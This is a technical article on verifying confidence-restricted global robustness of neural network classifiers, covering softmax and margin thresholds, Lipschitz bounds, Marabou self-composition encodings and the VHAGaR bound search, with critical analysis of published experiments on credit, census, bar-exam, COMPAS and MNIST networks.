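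Restricting the demand to confident inputs may not remove the contradiction if the classifier's score is discontinuous. Suppose a decision tree has two leaves with scores of −4 and +4, so its confidence is 0.982 everywhere. At κ = 0.98 no input is exempt, so only a constant tree has either property on R^m. The classifiers of Chen and colleagues have the same problem, because they add up fixed scores for the rules that an input satisfies, and the total jumps when a rule switches on or off. Their training procedure has to keep these jumps small.

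When κ is above 1/2, continuous logits always leave an exempt strip around the boundary. This strip can't become arbitrarily thin on a closed, bounded box, but it can on an unbounded domain. For example, the two-class classifier on R^2 with logits (x_1(1 + x_2²), 0) has the line x_1 = 0 as its boundary, and the strip's width shrinks towards zero as x_2 grows, so neither property holds for any ε.

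### The linear case

The simplest classifier with a strip takes a single number x and has logits (sx, 0) for some slope s > 0. It answers class 1 for x ≥ 0 and class 2 otherwise. The margin is s|x| and the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−s|x|)). Solving for the margin shows that confidence exceeds κ exactly when

s|x| > ln(κ/(1 − κ)).

Write t for the right-hand side. The confident inputs are those further than t/s from 0.

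The distance from a confident input to the other class is always at least t/s and can be arbitrarily close to it. The asymmetric property therefore holds exactly when εs ≤ t. For two confident inputs of different classes, the bound is 2t/s, so the symmetric property holds exactly when εs ≤ 2t.

With s = 1 and κ = 0.75, t is ln 3, or about 1.10. A tolerance of ε = 1.5 lies between 1.10 and 2.20, so the classifier has the symmetric property but not the asymmetric one. Athavale and colleagues use this case to show that the two definitions differ. The asymmetric property fails because the input 1.1 has confidence just above 0.75, while −0.4, which is 1.5 away, gets the other class with confidence 0.60.

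The same calculation works for linear classifiers with many inputs if s is the most that the difference between the two logits can change per unit of distance. The earlier classifier calls an image "bright" when its pixel sum S exceeds 392. If its logits are (S − 392, 0), its s under L-infinity is 784, the number of pixels. At κ = 0.9, t is about 2.20, so the asymmetric property holds only up to ε = 0.0028, less than one grey level.

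Dividing the logits by 100 doesn't change any predicted class, but it raises the permitted ε to 0.28. Confidence now exceeds 0.9 only for images whose average brightness is above 0.78 or below 0.22, so the property covers fewer inputs. The decision boundary hasn't moved, so the classifier is no harder to fool than before.

### Which property implies which?

The asymmetric property implies the symmetric one. Suppose the asymmetric property holds for ε and κ, and take two inputs within ε of each other that both have confidence above κ. Since the first is confident, they have the same class by the asymmetric property. The proof also works if the symmetric property uses a threshold higher than κ, and Athavale and colleagues state the implication in this form.

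On R^m or a box, the asymmetric property implies the symmetric property with twice the tolerance. If two confident inputs are at most 2ε apart, their midpoint is within ε of both. The midpoint must have the same class as each of them, so the two inputs have the same class. This explains the factor of two in the linear case.

The converse fails, and the gap can be much larger than a factor of two. For example, suppose a classifier has a single input x and logits (max(100x, −1), 0). For negative x, the margin is at most 1, so class 2's confidence is at most 0.731. At κ = 0.75, class 2 is therefore never confident, and the symmetric property holds for every ε. But class 1 reaches a confidence of 0.75 at x = 0.011, and the decision boundary is at x = 0, so the asymmetric property fails for any ε above 0.011.

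The verifier of Athavale and colleagues takes a separate threshold for each input, so it covers both definitions. Equal thresholds give the symmetric property, and a second threshold of 0.5 gives the asymmetric one, apart from ties. The second threshold can also lie between these two values. In the linear case, thresholds κ_1 and κ_2 give the condition εs ≤ t_1 + t_2, where t_1 and t_2 are the logarithm above evaluated at κ_1 and κ_2.

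### When does the collapse return?

If the confidence threshold κ is below 1/n, every input counts as confident, because the n softmax values sum to one and the largest is therefore at least 1/n. Both properties then become unrestricted global robustness, which only constant classifiers satisfy on R^m.

A threshold κ between 1/n and 1/2 may not be high enough, because with three or more classes, confidence on a boundary can be anywhere from 1/n to just under 1/2. If the logits are continuous and the class changes at a point where confidence exceeds κ, there are confident inputs of two classes arbitrarily close to that point, so both properties fail for every ε. On the toy classifier's diagonal, confidence rises from 0.333 at (0.25, 0.25) to 0.488 at (1, 1), so no threshold below 0.488 works on the box. A non-constant classifier can satisfy the properties at a threshold in this range only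 if a third class has nearly as much confidence wherever two classes tie.

**κ = 1/2 with two classes.** Here the asymmetric property again forces a constant classifier on R^m, as long as ties always go to the same class, say class 1. The proof needs no continuity:

- With two classes, confidence is exactly 1/2 when the logits tie and above 1/2 otherwise. Ties go to class 1, so every input of class 2 has confidence above 1/2.
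- Suppose some input has class 2. By the asymmetric property, every input within ε of it also has class 2.
- Those inputs have confidence above 1/2 as well, so the property applies to them in turn. A chain of steps carries class 2 to every point of R^m.

So either every input has class 2 or none does.

The symmetric property can still hold at κ = 1/2, but only if the logits tie across a whole strip. In an earlier example, the scores max(0, x − 1) and max(0, −x − 1) are both 0 from −1 to 1. Confident inputs of different classes are more than 2 apart, so the symmetric property holds for every ε up to 2. The asymmetric property fails because the tied inputs are assigned to class 1 and those just below −1 to class 2. In the linear case, the logits tie at only one point, and both properties fail.

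In 2024, Athavale and colleagues tested thresholds from 0.5 upwards and reported robustness at confidence values above 0.5 for two binary classifiers, which predict income and bar exam results. If a proof for a binary classifier holds at exactly κ = 0.5, the network gives a single answer on each set of inputs connected by chains, unless its logits tie across a whole strip. A proof at this threshold, the lowest possible for two classes, is therefore a reason to check whether the network's answer ever changes.

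With three or more classes, κ = 1/2 need not cause a collapse. The toy classifier has the asymmetric property at κ = 1/2 on the box for ε up to about 0.006, because "dark" always has a little probability. On R^2, the strip's width shrinks to zero as both pixels grow, so the property fails for every ε.

The margin definition of Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen avoids these cases. The margin is 0 on every boundary, however many classes there are, so any positive δ exempts the boundary.

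### From confidence to margin

To compare results that use softmax with results that use the margin, we need to convert one into the other. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by e^(z_i), where i is the predicted class, gives

conf = 1/(1 + Σ_{j≠i} e^(−(z_i − z_j))).

The sum has n − 1 terms. The largest comes from the runner-up and equals e^(−M), where M is the margin. The whole sum therefore lies between e^(−M) and (n − 1)e^(−M), which means that

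sigmoid(M − ln(n − 1)) ≤ conf ≤ sigmoid(M).

With two classes, ln(n − 1) is 0 and both bounds equal the confidence. With ten classes and a margin of 2.20, confidence can be anywhere between 0.5 and 0.9. It is near 0.9 if only the runner-up is competitive, and 0.5 if all nine other classes tie for second place. (Athavale and colleagues derive both bounds, but their paper prints the lower one with a plus sign in front of the logarithm. Three equal logits show that it must be a minus. The margin is 0 and the confidence is 1/3, while the printed bound would make it at least 2/3.)

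Conversely, confidence above κ implies a margin above ln(κ/(1 − κ)). *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) proves this for thresholds of at least 1/2 and uses it for a related asymmetric property, which requires a modified network, such as a pruned copy, to agree with the original wherever the original is confident. A margin guarantees confidence above κ only if it exceeds ln(κ/(1 − κ)) + ln(n − 1).

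For ten classes and κ = 0.9, these two values are 2.20 and 4.39. A network that is robust at every input with a margin of at least 2.20 is also robust at every input with confidence above 0.9. But robustness at every input with confidence above 0.9 guarantees robustness only for margins above 4.39. Inputs with margins in between may or may not be covered, depending on the other eight logits. With 1,000 classes, the gap between the two values grows to 6.9.

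### From margin to a guaranteed tolerance

Brau and colleagues point out that no non-constant classifier can be Lipschitz, because its predicted class jumps at the decision boundary. Its logits can be Lipschitz, though, which is enough to prove the restricted properties.

Let m_c(x) be the logit of class c minus the highest other logit. When the classifier predicts c, m_c(x) is positive and equals the margin. Suppose that moving the input by some distance changes each m_c by at most L times that distance. If the classifier predicts c at x with a margin above Lε, then m_c is still positive at any x′ within ε of x, so the classifier also predicts c at x′. The classifier is therefore robust with tolerance ε wherever the margin exceeds Lε.

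(In the earlier certificates, L was a constant for the whole logit vector. The constant for the margin is at most √2 times as large for L2 and twice as large for L-infinity.)

Confidence above κ implies a margin above t = ln(κ/(1 − κ)), whatever the number of classes, so the asymmetric property holds whenever Lε ≤ t. The symmetric property holds under the weaker condition Lε ≤ 2t. If x and x′ are confident inputs of different classes c and d, then m_c is above t at x and below −t at x′, a difference of more than 2t. Since m_c can change by at most Lε within a distance of ε, x and x′ must be more than ε apart.

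These are the conditions from the linear case with L in place of s, but they are now sufficient and not always necessary. The toy classifier has L = 8 under L-infinity. At κ = 0.75, the conditions guarantee the asymmetric property up to ε = 0.137 and the symmetric one up to ε = 0.275. The true limits are about 0.157 and 0.315.

According to Brau and colleagues, every feed-forward network built from standard layers other than attention is Lipschitz. For any κ above 1/2, t is positive, so each of these networks has both restricted properties for some positive ε. The remaining questions are how large ε can be and how low κ can be.

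Chen and colleagues use similar arithmetic to train their classifiers. With the sigmoid, a probability of 0.98 corresponds to a score of 3.89. If no change to the cheap features can lower any score by more than 3.89, a score that starts at 3.89 or above cannot become negative. This condition is stricter than the high confidence property because it rules out a drop from 2 to −3, which that property allows.

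Another of their properties limits how much the score can change when every feature moves by a small multiple of its standard deviation. For spam accounts, the multiple is 0.1 and the limit is 5, which protects accounts that the classifier flags with probability 0.993 or more. For spam links, the multiple is 1.5 and the limit is 15, which protects only links that the classifier flags with probability 0.9999997 or more.

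As with the certificates, a loose bound on L weakens the result, here by pushing κ towards 1 very quickly. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, gave an early version of the condition for L2 and a fast way to bound the constant. During training, they add a penalty to the logits of all the wrong classes, so that the correct class's logit has to exceed the others by the margin that the desired radius requires. They note that constant functions become optimal if this radius is extremely large, so the collapse reappears as a limiting case of training.

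For a network trained in the usual way, the bound was about 40 times the estimate of the true constant. If the true value of Lε is 1, the asymmetric property holds at κ = 0.73. With a bound 40 times too large, the condition proves it only for κ above 1 − 4 × 10^(−18), which double-precision arithmetic rounds to 1.

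## How can a verifier check every pair of nearby inputs when confidence comes from softmax?

Most verification tools analyze one run of one network, but global robustness concerns pairs of runs. The tools also handle softmax poorly because it contains exponentials. In 2024, Athavale and colleagues worked around both problems for small networks by joining two copies of a network into one, approximating softmax with straight lines, and giving the result to an existing solver called Marabou.

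### Two copies of one network

Marabou searches for numbers that satisfy a list of constraints. It accepts linear equations and inequalities, ReLUs, maxima, absolute values and either-or combinations of linear constraints. Given enough time, it either finds a solution or proves that none exists. Athavale and colleagues turn the asymmetric property into a search for a violation:

1. Write the network as constraints. Each neuron gets one variable for the weighted sum that enters it and another for the value that leaves it. A linear equation ties the sum to the previous layer, and a ReLU constraint ties the two variables together.
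2. Duplicate every variable and constraint. The first copy takes the input x and the second takes x′, with the same weights. Program verifiers call this self-composition.
3. Require x and x′ to be close. Each feature i has its own tolerance, so the constraint is |x_i − x′_i| ≤ ε_i. For a categorical feature, a tolerance below 1 forces the two values to be equal.
4. Negate the property. It fails exactly when x and x′ are close, x has confidence above κ, and the two classes differ.
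5. Split by class. Marabou cannot report which output is the highest, so each class c gets its own search. That search requires c to have the highest output in the first copy but not in the second.

The property holds if every search returns "unsat". If a search returns "sat", its solution contains two inputs that violate the property. For the toy lamp classifier with κ = 0.75 and ε = 0.2, the search for "left" could return (1, 0.68), which is classified as "left" with confidence 0.753, and (0.82, 0.86), which is classified as "right". At ε = 0.15, all three searches would return "unsat", because the property holds for ε up to about 0.157.

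Marabou supports ≤ and ≥ but not strict inequalities, so "not the highest" has to be encoded as "below the highest by at least some small constant". The search therefore misses pairs in which x′ is closer to a tie than that constant. The paper does not give the constant's value.

Using a second copy of the network makes the search much larger. Each ReLU is either on or off, so a network with 15 ReLUs has up to 2^15 = 32,768 on-off patterns, and two copies together have up to 2^30, about a billion. Marabou computes bounds on each neuron to rule out most patterns without checking them individually, but the worst-case number of patterns is still the square of the number for one copy.

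### Replacing softmax with straight lines

Afzal, Akshay and colleagues (2025) observe in *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks* that most work on robustness ignores confidence. A verifier that accounts for softmax confidence needs a version of softmax that its solver can handle. Athavale and colleagues build one in two steps.

The first step uses the bounds on confidence from the previous section, sigmoid(M − ln(n − 1)) and sigmoid(M), where M is the margin. They derive these by writing softmax with a log-sum-exp, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. With n − 1 terms, it exceeds the largest exponent by at most ln(n − 1). For the lamp image (1, 0.68), M is 1.28 and the bounds are 0.643 and 0.782, on either side of the true 0.753. Athavale and colleagues use the lower bound in place of the confidence. (This is the formula that their paper prints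 with a plus sign instead of a minus.)

The sigmoid is still a curve, so the second step replaces it with 35 line segments. Athavale and colleagues place them with the Remez algorithm, which keeps the largest error small, and they allow an error δ of up to 0.005. The sigmoid bends upwards to the left of 0 and downwards to the right. An upward-bending chain of segments is the maximum of its lines, and a downward-bending chain is the minimum, so Marabou can express both. With only four lines, q_1 to q_4, the formula is

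S = min(max(0, q_1, q_2), 0.5) + max(min(1, q_3, q_4), 0.5) − 0.5.

The first term follows the left half of the curve and then stays at about 0.5. The second stays at about 0.5 and then follows the right half. (The paper prints the second term with 0.5 and 1 swapped, which would make it equal to 1 everywhere.)

### How large is the error?

Write α = e^(−M), which lies between 0 and 1. The upper bound on confidence is then 1/(1 + α), and the lower bound is 1/(1 + (n − 1)α). Subtracting gives

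(n − 2)α / ((1 + α)(1 + (n − 1)α)).

This is close to 0 for a very confident input, where α is tiny. Setting the derivative to 0 shows that the gap is widest at α = 1/√(n − 1), where it equals

(n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)².

The sigmoid adds at most 2δ to the error, because the segments can be too low by up to δ and Athavale and colleagues subtract another δ to guarantee a lower bound. We call the total b.

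The replacement can underestimate the real confidence by up to b, so an input with real confidence above κ is guaranteed only a replacement value above κ − b. Certifying a network at κ therefore requires running the solver at κ − b. The soundness theorem also requires the replacement value to be above 1/2, because the proof that the altered network picks the same class as the original covers only those values. The lowest threshold the theorem covers is therefore 1/2 + b.

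| Classes | Widest gap | Bounds on confidence at that point | Lowest κ covered, plus 2δ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | equal | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.172 | 0.414 and 0.586 | 0.672 |
| 5 | 0.333 | 0.333 and 0.667 | 0.833 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 1 |

With ten classes, the lowest threshold is 1 + 2δ. No input has confidence above 1, so the theorem has nothing to say about any digit classifier. Athavale and colleagues put the practical limit at two to five classes. (They quote an error of about 0.171 for three classes, which assumes δ = 0.0001. With the 0.005 that their implementation allows, it would be 0.182.)

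The limit comes from this replacement, not from softmax. Confidence above κ implies a margin above ln(κ/(1 − κ)) for any number of classes, and Marabou can express a condition on the margin with a maximum and an inequality. A search with this condition needs no sigmoid or shift, and it covers every confident input. It is also never looser than the shifted search, because at a margin of ln(κ/(1 − κ)) the upper bound on confidence is exactly κ, so the lower bound is at least κ − b and the shifted search covers that margin too.

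For the toy classifier at κ = 0.75, the shifted search counts every input with a margin above 1.01 as confident, so it can prove the property only up to ε = 0.126. At ε = 0.14 it would return the pair (0.95, 0.69) and (0.81, 0.83) as a counterexample, although the first input's real confidence is 0.707, which is below κ. The margin condition proves the property up to ε = 0.137, and the true limit is 0.157. The 2026 method of Athavale and colleagues uses the margin condition.

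### Four small networks

Athavale and colleagues tested the 2024 method on four public datasets about people. German Credit has 1,000 bank customers, each labeled a good or bad credit risk. Adult is census data used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Law School covers about 27,000 students and is used to predict whether they will pass the bar exam. COMPAS is used to predict the risk that a criminal defendant will reoffend, and its network has three outputs, while the others have two.

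Each network has at most 50 neurons, and according to the 2026 paper, none of those tested had more than 15 ReLUs. The Law School network has four inputs, hidden layers of four and three neurons, and two outputs, for a total of 43 weights and biases. In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) estimate that exact methods can check this property for networks with up to a few hundred parameters.

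For German Credit, the tolerance ranged from 0.001 to 1 and κ from 0.5 to 0.9. Marabou found counterexamples for κ below 0.7 and proved robustness above 0.75, even at the larger tolerances. For the other three networks, Athavale and colleagues report robustness at confidence values above 0.5, and each proof took 50 seconds or less. Kresse, Yu and colleagues could not reproduce these times in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025). Some of their runs took minutes, even after they corresponded at length with the original team.

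Robustness above 0.5 would be impressive if the network had learned something difficult, but accuracy on these datasets is easy to misread because one class is much more common than the other. In German Credit, 700 of the 1,000 customers are good risks. About 75% of the complete records in Adult are of people who earn $50,000 or less, and about 95% of the law students eventually passed the bar.

| Dataset | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy of always giving the commonest answer | Reported robust above |
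| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German Credit | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Adult | 0.77 | about 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Law School | 0.94 | about 0.95 | 0.5 |
| COMPAS | 0.74 | depends on how the three classes are defined | 0.5 |

The German Credit network is no better than a constant answer as far as anyone can tell. If a fifth of the customers were held out for testing, chance alone would move the accuracy by about three points. The Law School network does slightly worse than a constant answer. The Adult network does slightly better, so it probably gives at least some people the rarer answer. (Kresse and colleagues reached 0.83 on a version of Adult, using networks built from logic gates.)

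### What does "robust above 0.5" imply?

The previous section proved that a two-class network satisfying the asymmetric property at exactly κ = 0.5 gives the same answer to all inputs connected by a chain of small steps. In these datasets, small steps can change the numeric features but not the categorical ones. The answer of a network that passes at 0.5 therefore cannot depend on any numeric feature, except where its logits tie across a whole strip.

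A threshold slightly above 0.5 loosens the condition a little. For the linear classifier with slope s, the condition at κ = 0.55 is εs ≤ 0.20. With ε = 0.001, the slope can be as high as 200, which is hardly a restriction. With ε = 1, it can be at most 0.2, so a feature that runs from 0 to 1 can barely affect the confidence.

Whatever the threshold, a large enough tolerance can also make the guarantee empty. Suppose ε is so large that any two inputs count as close. The guarantee then requires every input to have the same class as any confident input. So if both classes occur, the guarantee can hold only if no input is confident. With categorical features, the same argument applies within each group of people who share all their categories.

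Athavale and colleagues write that the German Credit network is robust "for all input distances" once confidence is at least 0.75. Their counterexamples at lower confidence show that the network gives both answers, and for tolerances below 1 the two inputs in a counterexample belong to the same group. If their claim is right, nobody in a group with such a counterexample gets an answer with confidence above 0.75, so the guarantee covers only applicants whose numeric features make no difference to the answer.

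In the linear case, the lowest safe κ satisfies ln(κ/(1 − κ)) = εs, so it rises towards 1 as ε grows. But Athavale and colleagues report a single threshold for tolerances that span a factor of a thousand, which also suggests that the network's confidence never got much above 0.75.

They acknowledge that a network with low confidence can pass vacuously. They reply that an accurate network with low confidence is miscalibrated, meaning that its confidence does not match how often it is right, and that fixing this is a separate problem. But a network that is right 71% of the time and reports a confidence of about 0.7 is well calibrated, and its guarantee at 0.75 would still be vacuous.

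Three details of the experiments could change this reading.

The paper does not state how the inputs are scaled. If age is in years, a tolerance of 1 means one year, and "all input distances" means only the distances tested. The German Credit result could then be real. The collapse at κ = 0.5 would remain, because it holds at any scale. For Law School, each feature ranges from −1 to 1 in the 2026 paper. At ε = 1, the centre of the input space is close to every input, so a network with the asymmetric property can reach high confidence in only one of the two answers.

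A network can make no use of its numeric features and still assign different classes to different categorical groups. The COMPAS network must do something like this. Athavale and colleagues found pairs of defendants who differ in ethnicity and get different classes, one of them with high confidence, yet they report that small changes do not flip high-confidence classifications. Kresse and colleagues use a version of COMPAS with seven categorical features and only one numeric feature. If the 2024 version is similar, robustness to numeric changes is easy to satisfy there. Categorical features could also explain how the Adult network does better than a constant classifier.

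With two classes, the only error in the confidence comes from approximating softmax with line segments. An error of 0.005 could raise the test's threshold from 0.5 to 0.505, which would exempt inputs with a margin below 0.02. At ε = 0.001 this allows a slope of 20, so a proof at a tiny tolerance need not imply a collapse. At ε = 1 it allows a slope of only 0.02. Using a small constant in place of a strict inequality has a similar effect.

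The most likely explanation is that the Law School network predicts that nearly everyone will pass, the Adult network's predictions depend mostly on categorical inputs, and the German Credit network rarely or never has confidence above 75%. This is an inference from the published numbers, and nobody has measured it. Anyone with the trained networks could check it by running the datasets through them, counting the predictions of each class and recording the highest confidence. Kresse and colleagues point out that the 2024 experiments did not establish that any input exceeds the threshold, but in 2026 Athavale and colleagues found Law School inputs with confidence above 0.6.

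### Fairness above a confidence threshold

Only the third step has to change to test the fairness version of the property, in which the two inputs differ in a sensitive attribute. Their other categorical features must match, and their numeric features may differ within a tolerance.

If that tolerance is zero, fairness does not need a confidence threshold to be achievable. A chain can change the sensitive attribute and nothing else, so any network that ignores the attribute is fair at every input. *CertiFair* (2022), by Khedr and Shoukry, reports that training with a penalty for unfairness improved global fairness by 96% without a significant drop in accuracy. The threshold therefore plays a different role here than it does in robustness. It weakens a demand that networks could already meet, by letting them use gender or ethnicity in less confident cases. (With any positive tolerance the collapse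 returns. A chain can switch gender back and forth while income creeps from one value to any other.)

The German Credit network passed at κ = 0.5 for gender in 10 seconds and for age in 11 seconds. With two classes, this threshold exempts only exact ties. So if the tolerance was zero, neither attribute ever changes the network's answer, apart from the small numerical gaps already described. This is a useful guarantee, whereas passing a robustness check at the same threshold would be a warning sign. Kresse and colleagues found that one of their own German Credit networks was also fair with respect to age at every threshold.

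The COMPAS network did much worse. Athavale and colleagues report counterexamples for gender at all confidence values. For ethnicity, Marabou found counterexamples at κ = 0.5 and κ = 0.99 within 26 seconds, and returned "unsat" at 0.999 after 171 minutes. Proving "unsat" usually takes longer than finding a counterexample because the solver has to exclude every pair. When Athavale and colleagues ran the real network on a counterexample, its confidence was 0.969. A network described as "fair above 0.999" can therefore be 96.9% confident about a defendant and still give a different answer if the ethnicity changes.

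Even the proof at 0.999 is uncertain, because the numbers do not fit the method as described. To certify a three-class network at 0.999, the solver should run at 0.999 − 0.171 = 0.828 and find nothing. But an input with a real confidence of 0.969 has a lower bound of at least 0.940, so that search should have found this pair. Perhaps the solver ran at 0.99 and 0.999 without subtracting 0.171. But then a counterexample from the search at 0.99 should have a real confidence of about 0.99 or more, not 0.969, and the proof at 0.999 would certify only thresholds above 1.

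The numbers do fit if the code contains the plus sign printed in the paper and kept in the published conference version. The replacement would then give this input a value between 0.984 and 0.992, so a search at 0.99 could find it and a search at 0.999 could not. This is again an inference. The plus sign would not make the proof wrong, because it makes the replacement too high instead of too low, so every confident input would still be included without a shift. But the line segments would have to be accurate to well within 0.001, the gap between 0.999 and 1, and the implementation allows an error of 0.005.

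## What is the lowest confidence above which a classifier is robust?

The 2024 method of Athavale and colleagues checks whether a classifier is robust above a threshold you choose. In the same year, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen introduced VHAGaR, a program that searches for the threshold itself. Given a classifier, a class c and a perturbation, it looks for the minimal globally robust bound, which is the smallest margin δ such that every input of class c with a margin of at least δ keeps its class when perturbed. The perturbation can be an L-infinity change or a change to the look of the image, such as brightening it or blackening a square.

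### From the smallest safe margin to the largest unsafe one

Let m_c be the logit of class c minus the highest other logit, as before. Written directly, the task is to

minimise δ such that, for all x and every x′ that the perturbation can produce from x: m_c(x) ≥ δ ⇒ m_c(x′) > 0.

The condition "for all x" is an obstacle to using a mixed-integer solver because it amounts to infinitely many constraints, one for each pair of images. Such a solver maximizes or minimizes a quantity over finitely many variables, some real and some restricted to 0 or 1, subject to a finite list of constraints.

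Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen therefore look for the worst violation:

maximise δ such that some x, and some x′ that the perturbation can produce from x, satisfy m_c(x) ≥ δ and m_c(x′) ≤ 0.

The solver now chooses x and x′ as well. The maximum, δ*, is the largest margin of any class-c input that the perturbation can push out of the class or into a tie. That input violates the property at every threshold up to and including δ*, and no input violates it at a higher one. The safe thresholds are therefore all the real numbers greater than δ*, which have no minimum. On a computer, the smallest safe threshold is δ* + Δ, where Δ is the smallest step the machine can represent.

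For the toy lamp classifier on the box, δ* is 0.8 for the class "left" with an L-infinity tolerance of 0.1. An image can leave the class only if its left pixel is at most 0.2 brighter than its right pixel, or if its left pixel has a brightness of at most 0.35. The margin is at most 0.8 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. The image (1, 0.8) has a margin of exactly 0.8 and can become (0.9, 0.9), which is a tie.

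### The two ends of the range

δ* is at least 0 and at most the largest margin that any input of class c reaches. Blackening the toy's left pixel produces both extremes. A "right" image always stays "right", because its other two logits don't change and the "left" logit drops to 0. No violation exists, so the maximisation has no solution, and Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen set δ* to 0 in this case. Every "right" image with a positive margin is robust.

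A "left" image always changes class, even (1, 0), which has the largest possible margin of 3. So δ* is 3, and the guarantee is vacuous because it covers only images with margins above 3, and there are none.

The guarantee can also be vacuous even when some inputs are robust. The images (1, 0) and (1, 0.25) both have a margin of 3. With an L-infinity tolerance of 0.4, no allowed perturbation changes the label of (1, 0) from "left", but (1, 0.25) can become (0.6, 0.65), which is "right". A threshold on the margin cannot separate these two images, so it has to exclude both.

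To show where a bound lies in this range, VHAGaR also computes the largest margin of each class, which requires only one copy of the network. The paper reports each bound as a percentage of that margin, so a bound of 100% gives a vacuous guarantee.

### Two copies and a binary variable per ReLU

Everything in a ReLU network is linear except the ReLUs. Take a ReLU with input v and output z, and suppose v always lies between l and u. VHAGaR adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

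z ≥ 0, z ≥ v, z ≤ u·a, z ≤ v − l(1 − a).

If a is 1, the last constraint becomes z ≤ v, so z equals v. If a is 0, the third constraint becomes z ≤ 0, so z is 0. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake introduced this encoding for local robustness in 2019. A ReLU whose input can never change sign needs no binary variable.

The encoding contains one copy of the network for x and another for x′, plus constraints that describe the perturbation. These constraints are linear for brightness and occlusion. Contrast multiplies every pixel by the same unknown factor, so its constraints are quadratic. VHAGaR handles rotation only for one fixed angle at a time.

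The conditions on the classes are also linear. The logit of c must exceed each other logit by at least δ in the first copy, and some target class t must have the highest logit in the second. VHAGaR solves one problem for each target class and takes the largest result. It doesn't use softmax, so even with ten classes it has none of the approximation error that limited the 2024 method of Athavale and colleagues to about five.

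The worst-case running time is exponential in the number of binary variables, and the second copy doubles that number. VHAGaR therefore uses two bounds that its solver, Gurobi, updates as it runs, which give useful results even if Gurobi does not finish. The lower bound is the largest margin of any violation found so far, and the upper bound is a margin that Gurobi has proved no violation exceeds. If you stop it after three hours, inputs with margins above the upper bound are provably robust, any threshold at or below the lower bound provably fails, and the thresholds in between remain undecided.

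### Links between matching neurons

Corresponding neurons in the two copies often behave alike, and giving the solver this information reduces the computation it needs. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen illustrate this with a 4 by 4 image and a perturbation that blackens the top-left pixel. The network has four ReLUs in its first layer, two in its second, and two outputs. Together, the two copies have 12 binary variables, which allow 2^12 = 4,096 on-off patterns.

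- **Pixels.** Fifteen pixels are equal in both copies. The top-left one can only be lower in the second copy.
- **First layer.** Only one neuron reads the top-left pixel, and it does so with a weight of 1. Its output can only fall, so it cannot be off in the first copy and on in the second. The other three neurons receive the same inputs in both copies, so their outputs and binary variables are equal.
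- **Second layer.** One neuron gives the falling output a weight of 1, so its own output can only fall. The other gives it a weight of −1, so its output can only rise.

Each of the three equal pairs has two possible patterns, and each of the three ordered pairs has three. That leaves 2³ × 3³ = 216 patterns instead of 4,096. These links hold for every image, so they rule out no violations.

In larger networks, a neuron often receives some inputs that rise and others that fall. When this happens, VHAGaR compares the bounds on the two matching neurons. If the bounds overlap but still allow an ordering, it solves a small optimisation problem for the difference between the neurons, stopping as soon as the sign of that difference is clear.

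### An attack without a given input

An ordinary adversarial attack searches for a change that flips the class of a given input, but VHAGaR must also find the input. Its "hyper-adversarial attack" selects 10,000 starting images with a wide range of margins from a pool made up of a dataset and an equal number of random images. It then adjusts each image and its perturbation together by gradient steps, both to raise the image's margin and to make the perturbed version change class. These goals conflict because images with high margins are harder to flip, so the attack gives the second goal slightly more weight until the class has changed.

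In the paper's example, which uses a small network like the one above, the attack starts from six images with margins of 1 to 6. It ends with all six at a margin of 2, and blackening the pixel flips them all. Here 2 equals δ*, although the attack alone cannot prove that no image with a larger margin can be flipped. Given 2 as a lower bound, the solver can discard any pattern that cannot reach this margin, such as every pattern in which all four first-layer ReLUs are off for the original image. The attack also provides starting values for the binary variables that take the same value in more than 95% of the successful images.

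Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen measured what these additions contribute on six test cases. The full program was on average 78.6 times faster than the plain encoding, but that average comes almost entirely from two cases, a 3 by 3 occlusion and a 3 by 3 patch, in which the attacker may change the square's pixels at will. The plain encoding ran out of time on both after 180 minutes, while VHAGaR took less than one minute. In the other four cases, which involved brightness and translation, the full program was two to five times faster. The links account for most of the gain on the occlusion and the patch, since removing only the attack made almost no difference there.

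### Bounds for different perturbations

The main experiments cover six networks with 20 to 2,077 neurons. Four classify MNIST digits, one classifies greyscale pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, and one classifies CIFAR-10 photographs. The solver had three hours for each pair of an original class and a target class, and the results are averages over these pairs.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen extended Marabou with a binary search over thresholds. The average gap between the upper and lower bounds was 154.7 for this version of Marabou and 1.9 for VHAGaR. These gaps appear to be in logits, because VHAGaR's gaps in the main results average about 3% of the largest margin, or 1.8 logits.

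The comparison makes VHAGaR look better than it should. Marabou's average upper bound is above 100% of the largest margin for every network and perturbation, so its guarantees were vacuous on average. Replacing these bounds with the largest margin would have removed much of the gap. The two programs' results also conflict in three rows for the 550-neuron MNIST network. For a 3 by 3 patch near the centre, for example, Marabou's lower bound is 24% and VHAGaR's upper bound is 13%. A lower bound should come from a real violation, so the two bounds cannot both be right if they average over the same pairs of classes. The paper does not explain the conflict.

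These are VHAGaR's bounds for that network. A range means that the solver ended with a gap between the two bounds.

| Perturbation | Bound (% of largest margin) | Minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black 5 by 5 square in a corner | 9 | 0.8 |
| Black 5 by 5 square near the centre | 20 | 0.4 |
| Brightening by up to 0.1 | 15–22 | 180 |
| Brightening by up to 0.25 | 29–31 | 94 |
| L-infinity change of up to 0.05 | 23–44 | 180 |
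| L-infinity change of up to 0.1 | 49–59 | 166 |
| Rotation by 1 degree | 71–74 | 1.4 |
| Rotation by 10 degrees | 80–81 | 1.6 |
| Shift by 1 to 3 pixels along both axes | 93 | 3.8 |

On average, the highest margin of any image in the dataset is 30% of the largest possible margin. So the guarantee typically covers no MNIST image, whether the input change is an L-infinity change of 0.1, a rotation or a shift.

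Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen find the high bounds for small rotations and shifts counterintuitive. A likely explanation is that the bound has to hold for every image in the pixel box, and the worst images are not digits. Shifting a fine checkerboard by one pixel swaps its black and white pixels, and rotating it by one degree blends neighbouring pixels and partly washes out the pattern. Digits change much less because they have broad strokes.

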